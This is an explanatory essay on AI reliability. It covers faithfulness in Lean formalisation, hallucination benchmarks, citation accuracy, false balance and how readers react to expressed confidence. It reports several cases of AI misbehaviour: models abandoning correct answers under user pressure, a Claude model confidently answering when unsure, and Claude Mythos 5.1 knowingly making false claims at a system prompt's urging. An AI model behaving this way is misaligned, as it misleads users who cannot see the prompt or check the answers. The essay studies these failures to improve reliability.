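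Two other certificates in the study have no such assumptions but still don't settle the intended conjectures. The first conjecture is about an equation with a parameter $a$, and the study's wording accidentally allowed $a=0$. The equation then reduces to $0=0$, which every function satisfies, so the model could offer $f(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)+x^4$ as a counterexample. The second is about generalised surfaces made of layers. The wording left out the requirement that each layer have a whole-number weight, and the model built a counterexample from layers with fractional weights.

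Lean's result was correct in both cases, and the formal statements matched the study's wording. But that wording differed from what the conjectures' authors meant, so comparing it with the Lean code could not have revealed the error.

### How often AI gets the statement wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured this on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For their main system, a GPT-5.2 agent, human reviewers then examined every translation that compiled but was rejected by the judges. For the other systems, two newer models reviewed the rejections.

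Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, used their system to formalise 20 whole research papers on mathematical optimisation. Two experts then compared each Lean statement with its source.

| Translator | Source | Wrong, as a share of the statements that compiled | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised model from 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | At least 58% | AI |
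| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean's error messages | Zhang and colleagues | At least 27% | Human |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhang and colleagues | At least 0.5% | AI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Zhang and colleagues | At least 1.4% | AI |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in several roles | Bai and colleagues | 4.3% | Human |

The textbook figures are minimums because they count only errors among the rejected translations. An expert found that 3 of 70 accepted translations by the GPT-5.2 agent were wrong, which would bring its rate to about 30%. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Even so, the newest models clearly make far fewer of these errors than models from a year earlier.

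Research papers are harder to translate, and each item is another chance to make a mistake. Bai and colleagues found 21 unfaithful statements among 494, although all 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`. The errors clustered, so 13 of the 20 papers had none, while in the worst paper 6 of 24 statements were wrong. With an average of about 25 items per paper, only about a third of the papers would have been free of errors if each item had independently had a 4.3% chance of being wrong.

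Trying to make a file compile can cause translation errors. When GPT-5.2 translated the 227 textbook statements without tools, 54 compiled and the judges accepted 45 of those. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The judges accepted more translations overall, but the share of compiling translations that they rejected rose from 17% to 37%. In runs with error messages, they accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps and 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, but a designer can still treat a long series of repairs as a sign that somebody should read the result.

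### Checking the statement

The easiest way to avoid a wrong definition is to use one that experts have already checked. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. For any other theorem, a Lean expert has to check the statement.

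Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* gives two short files that use custom definitions to "prove" false claims. One proves that $2+2=5$ by redefining the plus sign, and the other proves that 1 is prime by leaving out the requirement that a prime be at least 2. Two kernels accept both files. Stating the theorem in a separate challenge file would expose the new plus sign, but Rute warns that the challenge file may itself misstate the theorem.

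Programs can find some errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes tests that search for values that make a theorem false and for conditions that contradict each other. The authors ran them on about 10,000 problems from five collections that researchers use to compare AI provers. The tests found 398 defects that Lean could confirm, though some occur in copies of the same problem in different versions of a collection. One problem required a sequence to repeat every $N$ places and no smaller number of places. Every sequence "repeats" after 0 places, so none met the condition, and a proof that assumed it could reach any conclusion. Trying 0 would also have exposed the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

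These tests can't detect when half a theorem is missing, because the remaining half is usually true and consistent. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) therefore checks each formal statement against a set of related theorems. This also avoids comparing the statement to a single reference version, which can mean rejecting correct statements written in a different form.

Back-translation compares meanings more directly. One model translates the Lean code into English without seeing the original text, since it might otherwise inadvertently correct an error. A second model, the judge, then compares the English with the original. Khaitan and colleagues also told their translating model to translate any errors literally. On an early draft, their judge found that a link between two coordinate systems was missing, which made one condition impossible to satisfy, and that a theorem had lost part of its conclusion.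 The researchers corrected both errors. The judge passed all 13 final certificates, including the two for misworded conjectures, because it compared each certificate with the wording it was given.

AI judges also reject correct translations, and as translators improve, a rejection becomes less likely to indicate a real error. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct translations and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If 30% of all translations are incorrect, 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 1% are incorrect, that share falls to 8%, but acceptances become more reliable, with the share of accepted translations that are incorrect falling from 4.5% to 0.1%. When GPT-5.2 judged the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the reviewers classified only 4 of its 54 rejections as real errors.

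Those figures assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the translator's. *M2F* (2026), a paper on another system for formalising textbooks, treats human reading as the only real test of faithfulness because AI reviewers can share the same blind spots. A Meta project supports this caution. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, but it had relied mainly on other AIs to check faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user who looked at one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of that book's target statements as formalised, and he said he could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error.

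Expert reading is slow, and experts disagree. Three reviewers gave the faulty statement about matrices scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. An important theorem should therefore have at least two readers, who should read the definitions as well as the last line.

### When the written proof is different

A faithful statement and a valid formal proof together establish the theorem. They don't establish that the proof in the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises it as

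$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and says that both factors are non-negative. At $x=0$ the right-hand side is $-1$, while $p(0)=1$. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true and Lean accepted a proof of it, but the written proof is still wrong.

The usual loop between a model and Lean makes the formal proof more likely to differ from the written one. The loop ends when Lean accepts any proof of the statement, so if a written step is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it. The model may also replace a correct step with one that is easier to formalise.

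The researchers found such changes in one of the year's best-known results. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for decades mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", or become infinitely fast or steep, in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) drew attention to the formal Lean proof released with it.

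Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper bounds a function $N^{-1}F$ and its derivatives up to order $m$, using the derivatives of another function $F$. The written version needs four extra derivatives of $F$, and the closest Lean version needs five:

$$\text{Paper: }\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\qquad\quad\text{Lean: }\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The paper's argument splits $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$ that is a pair of whole numbers. A bound on $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ limits the size of the wave at frequency $k$ to a constant times $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives can multiply this by $|k|^m$, and applying $N^{-1}$ by another $|k|$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the sum of $|k|^{-r}$ over all non-zero frequencies is finite whenever $r$ is above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses five, so it sums $|k|^{-4}$ instead.

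This short calculation supports the paper's estimate, but Lean hasn't checked it. The Lean proof of blow-up uses the weaker estimate, so the theorem is proved whether or not the paper's estimate is correct.

The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions are the same, the paper bounds a term involving pressure by the size of the difference between them. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound clearly implies the other. The paper's proof also cites a theorem from the literature that the Lean proof avoids. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review, just as it would without the Lean code, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

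They go a little far in suggesting that a Lean check may offer no confidence at all in the written argument. Any proof of a false theorem must contain an error, and the check rules out that the theorem is false. But a written proof of a true theorem can still be wrong, and a mathematician who uses one of its lemmas needs that lemma to be true.

If the Lean proof is translated back into English, somebody still has to compare the two arguments. *FaithSieve* (2026) approaches the problem more directly by turning each step of the written proof into its own Lean statement. A model then grades whether each statement captures that step, with the same objects and the implication in the same direction. Asking a model to look for mismatches is also quick. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes, although the researchers had told it which lemma to examine.

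### What the impossibility result means

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate all mathematics faithfully if it must always give an answer. They imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial $p$ with whole-number coefficients and defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which $p(n,x_1,\dots,x_9)=0$ has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets $r=1/(n+1)$ and states that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$.

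The algebra is trivial, but $r$ is undefined unless there is an $n$ for which the polynomial has no solution. The simpler polynomial $x_1+x_2-n$ has the solution $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$ for every $n$, so $r$ is undefined. A faithful translator should notice this and decline to translate the claim. But Mathlib's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives $n=0$ and $r=1$, and it compiles.

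Deciding whether $n$ exists for every polynomial is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether any given computer program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so none can correctly determine, for every such passage, whether it can translate the passage or must decline.

This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't predict how often an AI will mistranslate an ordinary paper. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no method works for every program. A translator can also decline to translate a claim, or add "if $n$ exists" to the theorem and tell the reader. The difficulty comes from the mathematics, so human translators also face it. A careful author would prove that $n$ exists before using it. Measured error rates are a better guide to how much checking a translation needs.

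### Rewriting "verified in Lean"

A model might write, "OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has been verified in Lean." A reader could take "proof" to mean the paper, which Lean did not check. A better version is "Lean has checked a formal proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, but it hasn't checked the written proof in OpenAI's paper, which uses different estimates in at least two places."

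## Checking a factual claim

The evidence that DNA carries hereditary information comes from experiments, so a proof assistant can't check the claim. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA from one strain of bacteria could pass a heritable trait to another. Critics suspected that traces of protein in the samples were responsible. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used a different method. They tracked which part of a virus enters the bacteria it infects and found that it was mostly the DNA. Biologists now write DNA sequences, insert them into cells and get the traits they predicted.

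A model may state this claim flatly because it meets four conditions:

- Several independent lines of evidence support it, so one faulty method couldn't have produced them all.
- The experts agree on it and can say why.
- It has survived serious attempts to refute it.
- Nobody who knows the evidence still disputes it. Arguments among politicians or on social media don't count.

A model should not state a contested claim as certain. Many studies have found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among people who don't drink. Studies that compare people with different genes for processing alcohol have mostly found no such benefit, and researchers disagree about how to reconcile the two. A model can state both findings without hedging, but it should leave open whether moderate drinking protects the heart.

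A claim that rests on one study fails the first condition, even if the study's statistics are strong. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled from Switzerland to Italy faster than light. The result was very unlikely to be due to chance, but a loose fibre-optic cable had thrown off the timing. That autumn, a model could have stated as certain that OPERA had reported the measurement, but not that neutrinos travel faster than light.

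Single findings are even weaker evidence when researchers test many ideas and report the ones that work. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests confirm 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings are false. Statisticians call the expected share of false findings the false discovery rate. If a second team repeats all 125 tests independently and equally well, it confirms 64 true findings and about two false ones, and the share of false findings falls to 3%.

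In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied methods that use one AI model to look for patterns in another's behaviour, and found false discovery rates between 40% and 95%. A statistical filter lowered the rate to about 10%, but the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns on average. A language model that has read about one such pattern should name the study and describe the pattern as reported.

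### Why a model can be wrong about a settled fact

A model can get a settled fact wrong if it didn't learn that fact in training. Many web pages mention that DNA carries hereditary information, but few give the page numbers of Avery's paper. Kalai and colleagues, who proposed the scoring rule described earlier, argue that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model trained only on that text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

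Dates, figures and citations are riskier than the gist of a claim. If a model hasn't retained someone's birthday, 365 dates are plausible, and the sentence reads equally well with any of them. A model that can't look up the detail can often leave it out, as in "Avery's group showed this in the 1940s."

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released by the company Artificial Analysis in October 2026, tests how often models make such mistakes on hard questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for declining to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right.

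Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, but Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, at 68%. Fable's net score of 46 means that it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. Gemini's hallucination rate is 11%, so if $r$ and $w$ are its percentages of right and wrong answers,

$$r-w=54,\qquad w=0.11\,(100-r)$$

which gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table compares the two models, and its last three rows apply different penalties for a wrong answer.

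| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or only partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 76% | 93% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a 9-point penalty | −130 | 17 |

Fable scores above zero only when a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. Under the threshold rule, a 9-point penalty suits a reader who needs 90% confidence, and for that reader Fable's answers would do more harm than good. These scores describe Fable's default behaviour, since it might decline more questions if the prompt stated the penalty.

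The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

Models have improved quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, when even the best scored only slightly above zero. But a model can answer more questions correctly and also make more false claims. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, Opus 5 is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but invents facts slightly more often. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers.

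*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA. Another test, in 12 languages, used facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate on that test but still got 12.1% wrong.

All these tests use deliberately hard questions, and AA-Omniscience doesn't let models search the web. Their error rates are therefore much higher than a user would see on everyday questions, but they are a good reason to doubt obscure details that a model recalls from memory.

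### Facts that expire

"The Riemann hypothesis is unproved" was true from 1859 until November 2026 and is now false. A model such as Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data ends in June 2026, has to search to find this out.

Some facts change much faster. Since November 2025 the top of the AA-Omniscience ranking has passed from Claude 4.1 Opus to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which is at least four changes in about a year. If a fact changes at random $r$ times a year on average, the chance that it hasn't changed after $m$ years is

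$$e^{-rm}$$

With four changes a year, there is only a 14% chance that the leader is still the same after six months, so a model that names the leader from memory will usually be wrong.

The past rate of change is not always a good guide to whether a claim is still true. In 2025, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years, which suggested that a proof in any given year was very unlikely. Then AI models began to settle famous problems within months of each other. A model should now search before it calls any well-known problem open. Claims that something hasn't happened are especially easy to get wrong, because thousands of old pages repeat them and most of those pages will never be updated.

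A model can apply these rules:

- **Answer from memory** if the fact can't change, such as the year Riemann proposed his hypothesis, or if it is settled and well known.
- **Search** if the fact could have changed since the training data ended and a change would matter to the reader. Prices, laws, records, office holders and anything "latest" or "not yet" belong here.
- **Attach a date** if the fact could change again. When the model can't search, it should give the date its training data ended: "As of June 2026 nobody had proved it, but I can't check for anything newer."
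- **Say that nothing has changed** only after finding a recent source that confirms it, or after a search that would almost certainly have turned up a change.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fact has changed, and a search would have a 95% chance of finding the change. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the fact has changed falls to about 0.6%. If the search had only a 50% chance of finding the change and finds nothing, the chance is still about 5%, so the model should say "I found no sign of a change" and give the date of the search.

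### How search helps and misleads

Search gives a model facts that are too new or too rare for it to have learned, but it also introduces new errors. The cited page may not exist, or it may not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems because a program can detect a dead link, but somebody has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

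Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web links and then checked each link against the sentence it was meant to support. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the sentence only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

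When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine too many pages. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the unsupported claims.

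Other measurements vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Part of the difference comes from how citations are scored. Onweller and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if their AI judge is uncertain, and they treat a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it. Their figures may therefore be too low, and don't cover the newest models. Even at 94% accuracy, a report with 50 citations would contain about three inaccurate ones.

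Current models still have trouble judging what a source contributes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 cites literature "with only shallow contextual relevance". To check a citation, a model should find the passage that supports its sentence and compare the numbers, dates and names in the two. If no passage supports the sentence, the model should change or remove the sentence.

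*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs an AI judge to require citations for concrete factual claims, results, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for introductions, transitions or summaries of claims already cited. This is a sensible default for research reports. In ordinary conversation, a model can also leave out the source for well-known facts such as the capital of France.

Several pages that agree may all depend on one source, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. On November 24, 2026, *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) still described the proof as a claim that researchers needed to check, three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it. The page is labeled an "AI-assisted editorial synthesis" and takes its account of the announcement from a single article in The Conversation, so a model that counted the page and the article as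 separate evidence would count the same report twice.

Headlines from the day before show why a model shouldn't settle a question by counting how many sources agree. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) treated the problem as solved, while TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) hedged. Neither outlet had checked the proof, so the model should go to the certificate and the records of the people who ran the checks. It should also compare dates, because sound advice can become outdated quickly. Yates's caution on November 20 that "a claimed proof is not yet an accepted proof" was good advice then but was out of date by the next day.

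Copies can also introduce errors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would add up to 142%. Artificial Analysis instead divides wrong answers by the questions the model didn't get right. Those were 46% of the total, so a rate of 88% means that the model answered about 40% of all questions wrong. A model that used the article's definition would report more than twice as many wrong answers as there were.

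### Disputed and settled claims

A model can mislead by stating a disputed claim as settled, as in "Moderate drinking protects the heart." It can also mislead by presenting a settled claim as disputed, which is often called false balance, as in "Some scientists believe humans are warming the climate, but others disagree."

Journalists presented settled questions as disputed long before chatbots did. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. Language models learn from old newspapers too, so they may treat as open some disputes that ended long ago or never divided the experts.

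Before writing "experts disagree", a model should be able to name who disagrees and what evidence they have. If it can't, it should search, and if the search finds only people outside the field or arguments that researchers have already answered, it should drop the phrase. Before calling a claim settled, the model should look for the best evidence against it, because almost any claim has some web page in its favour.

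The settled and disputed parts of a subject often need separate sentences. A model can state flatly that humans have warmed the climate. It is less certain how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and the IPCC gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

### When the user objects

Models sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user objects. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and every model became less accurate.

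In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Never changing an answer would therefore have left many errors uncorrected. Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when the objection cited a source, so a model should read the source before changing its answer.

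How much an objection should count depends on how sure the model was. Suppose users object to half of a model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. If the model was 90% sure, a bare objection should lower its confidence to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.5}\approx0.64$$

and it should check the answer again. If it was 99.9% sure, its confidence should fall only to 99.5%. A user who insists that Paris isn't the capital of France should get the same answer again, with a reason, while a user who questions an obscure date has given the model good grounds to look it up.

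These models are old, and newer ones may resist pressure better. In Anthropic's own audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user) than earlier Claude models. But it did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. The drop came from cases in which the system prompt, a set of instructions that users usually don't see, pushed the model towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claims as false but made them anyway, partly because it thought they would do little harm. A user who can't see the system prompt may take such claims as sincere.

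### Marking up an answer

Suppose a small business asks a language model in early December 2026 whether Claude Fable would be good at answering factual questions, and the model drafts five sentences. The table shows how it should treat each one.

| Draft sentence | Mark | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Claude Fable is made by Anthropic." | Flat | "Anthropic makes Claude Fable." |
| "It costs $10 per million input tokens." | Dated | "When Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026, it cost $8 per million input tokens." |
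| "It gets 68% of factual questions right." | Sourced | "On Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test of hard questions without web search, Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong." |
| "The newest version knows even more." | Hedged | "Fable 5.2 probably knows at least as much, but those figures are for 5.1." |
| "Its citations are 94% accurate." | Removed | |

The $10 in the second sentence comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a June announcement that is still online. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the newer price. The draft's third sentence left out the name of the test and the wrong answers, which matter more to this business than the right ones.

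The model removes the last sentence because the 94% was measured on an older version of Claude, using search and a different set of tasks. Adding "probably" wouldn't help, since the source contains no evidence about Fable. If the business needs to know how reliable Fable's citations are, the model can suggest checking a sample of them against the pages they cite.

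## How readers respond to expressed certainty

Hedges, dates and sources help a business only if they change what it does with the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, a choice to act on its answers. Somebody who distrusts chatbots may still copy an answer from one because a deadline is an hour away. Appropriate reliance means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

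Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. Ana follows all 100 answers. Ben trusts the model less and follows 50 answers chosen at random, of which about 35 are right and 15 are wrong. Chloe follows 69 answers, of which 63 are right and 6 are wrong. Ben is no better than Ana at choosing which answers to follow, since about 70% are right in both cases. Chloe is better at choosing, since 91% of the answers she follows are right.

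To choose as well as Chloe does, a reader needs information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Ben would just act like Ana if he had more trust, and a warning on every answer would only make Ana act like Ben.

### Longer explanations, more belief

Readers can learn little from a model's ordinary explanations about how likely its answers are to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each was right.

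People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models' internal confidence in the same answers had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

Other participants saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Most of them lacked the knowledge to check an explanation, so the result may not hold for readers who can follow the argument.

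Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". To simulate a model whose wording always matches its confidence, they kept only the trials in which the two agreed. In those trials, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't give the reader a better one, so a hedge is more useful with a source or some other way to check the answer.

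### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on people who could look things up. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. Half the answers opened with a hedge in two of these groups, which was first-person in one ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

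| What the group saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by too little to rule out chance. When the researchers compared the two directly, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges lead to better answers than impersonal ones.

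The hedges undid most of the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time, but they didn't make it helpful, since the group with no AI did best.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate when an answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it wasn't (73.6%). The most likely explanation is that the hedges made people more careful with every answer. That helps when half the answers are wrong, but if 95% were right, people would apply most of the extra care to answers that didn't need it.

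Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges that did carry information. They showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle game in which an AI picks pieces from a person's descriptions. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to messages about wrong moves. With these changes, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still 74% of the right ones.

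Suppose half of an AI's moves are right. If people accept right and wrong moves equally often, half of the moves they accept will be right. At the acceptance rates for messages with descriptions and well-placed hedges, the share rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.74}{0.5\times0.74+0.5\times0.36}\approx0.67$$

No deployed model can identify exactly which of its moves are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors, people deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions. The researchers warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

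Hedges that models add without prompting are about as uninformative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.56 for them on a set of questions that included some with missing context. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. These figures imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong and that only 11 of those had a hedge. A reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors.

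### Labels, percentages and shaded words

Developers can also show confidence outside the text of the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several ways of doing so on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering, correctly or incorrectly, a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots showed a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or icons for the sources below the answer. One version combined source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree".

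In one experiment, people rated high-confidence answers 0.15 points more accurate on a five-point scale than low-confidence ones. They also rated right answers only 0.15 points above wrong ones, even though the wrong answer to a drug question gave five times the correct dose. The researchers assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right, so the experiment measures how strongly people react to expressed confidence, but not whether accurate confidence levels would help.

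Readers trusted percentages slightly less than confidence labels or source icons. That may be reasonable, because "85%" indicates a 15% chance of error, which "high confidence" leaves unstated. Yet most of the eight people interviewed beforehand preferred percentages because they seemed more exact.

The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. A designer with a reliable record of how often past answers were right can avoid this confusion by writing "About 85 in 100 answers like this one have been right."

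Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people with weak number skills often misread percentages. This is another reason to give a phrase as well as a number when the exact chance matters.

More detailed uncertainty indicators can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

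None of the ways of showing uncertainty improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. Shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, for both right and wrong answers. People may have assumed the unshaded words had been checked.

Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for the group without uncertainty information. This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to hedge the doubtful step, but that advice assumes the model can tell which step is doubtful, and Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that their model's scores were overconfident. A designer should therefore test whether the marked steps really contain more errors before showing the marks.

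### Whether readers check

People say they check a chatbot's answers more often than they do. In a survey of 1,000 US adults by Warren and colleagues, about 96% said they verified answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common methods. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have read only the titles of the links.

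Sources can mislead readers who don't open them. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers that contain references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, and typically lose that trust once they check. In the interviews by Warren and colleagues, people preferred to see the relevant passage next to the claim, which takes less effort than opening the source and searching for it. An excerpt also makes it easier to notice when the source doesn't support the claim.

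### After a confident mistake

Most of these experiments tested a reader's first reaction, but people who use a model every day also learn from its record. Zhou and colleagues studied this by turning their quiz about capital cities into a game. In each round, participants chose whether to follow an AI called Marvin or look the answer up, and then learned whether Marvin had been right. They gained a point for following a right answer and lost a point for following a wrong one. Each version had 25 participants and 50 rounds.

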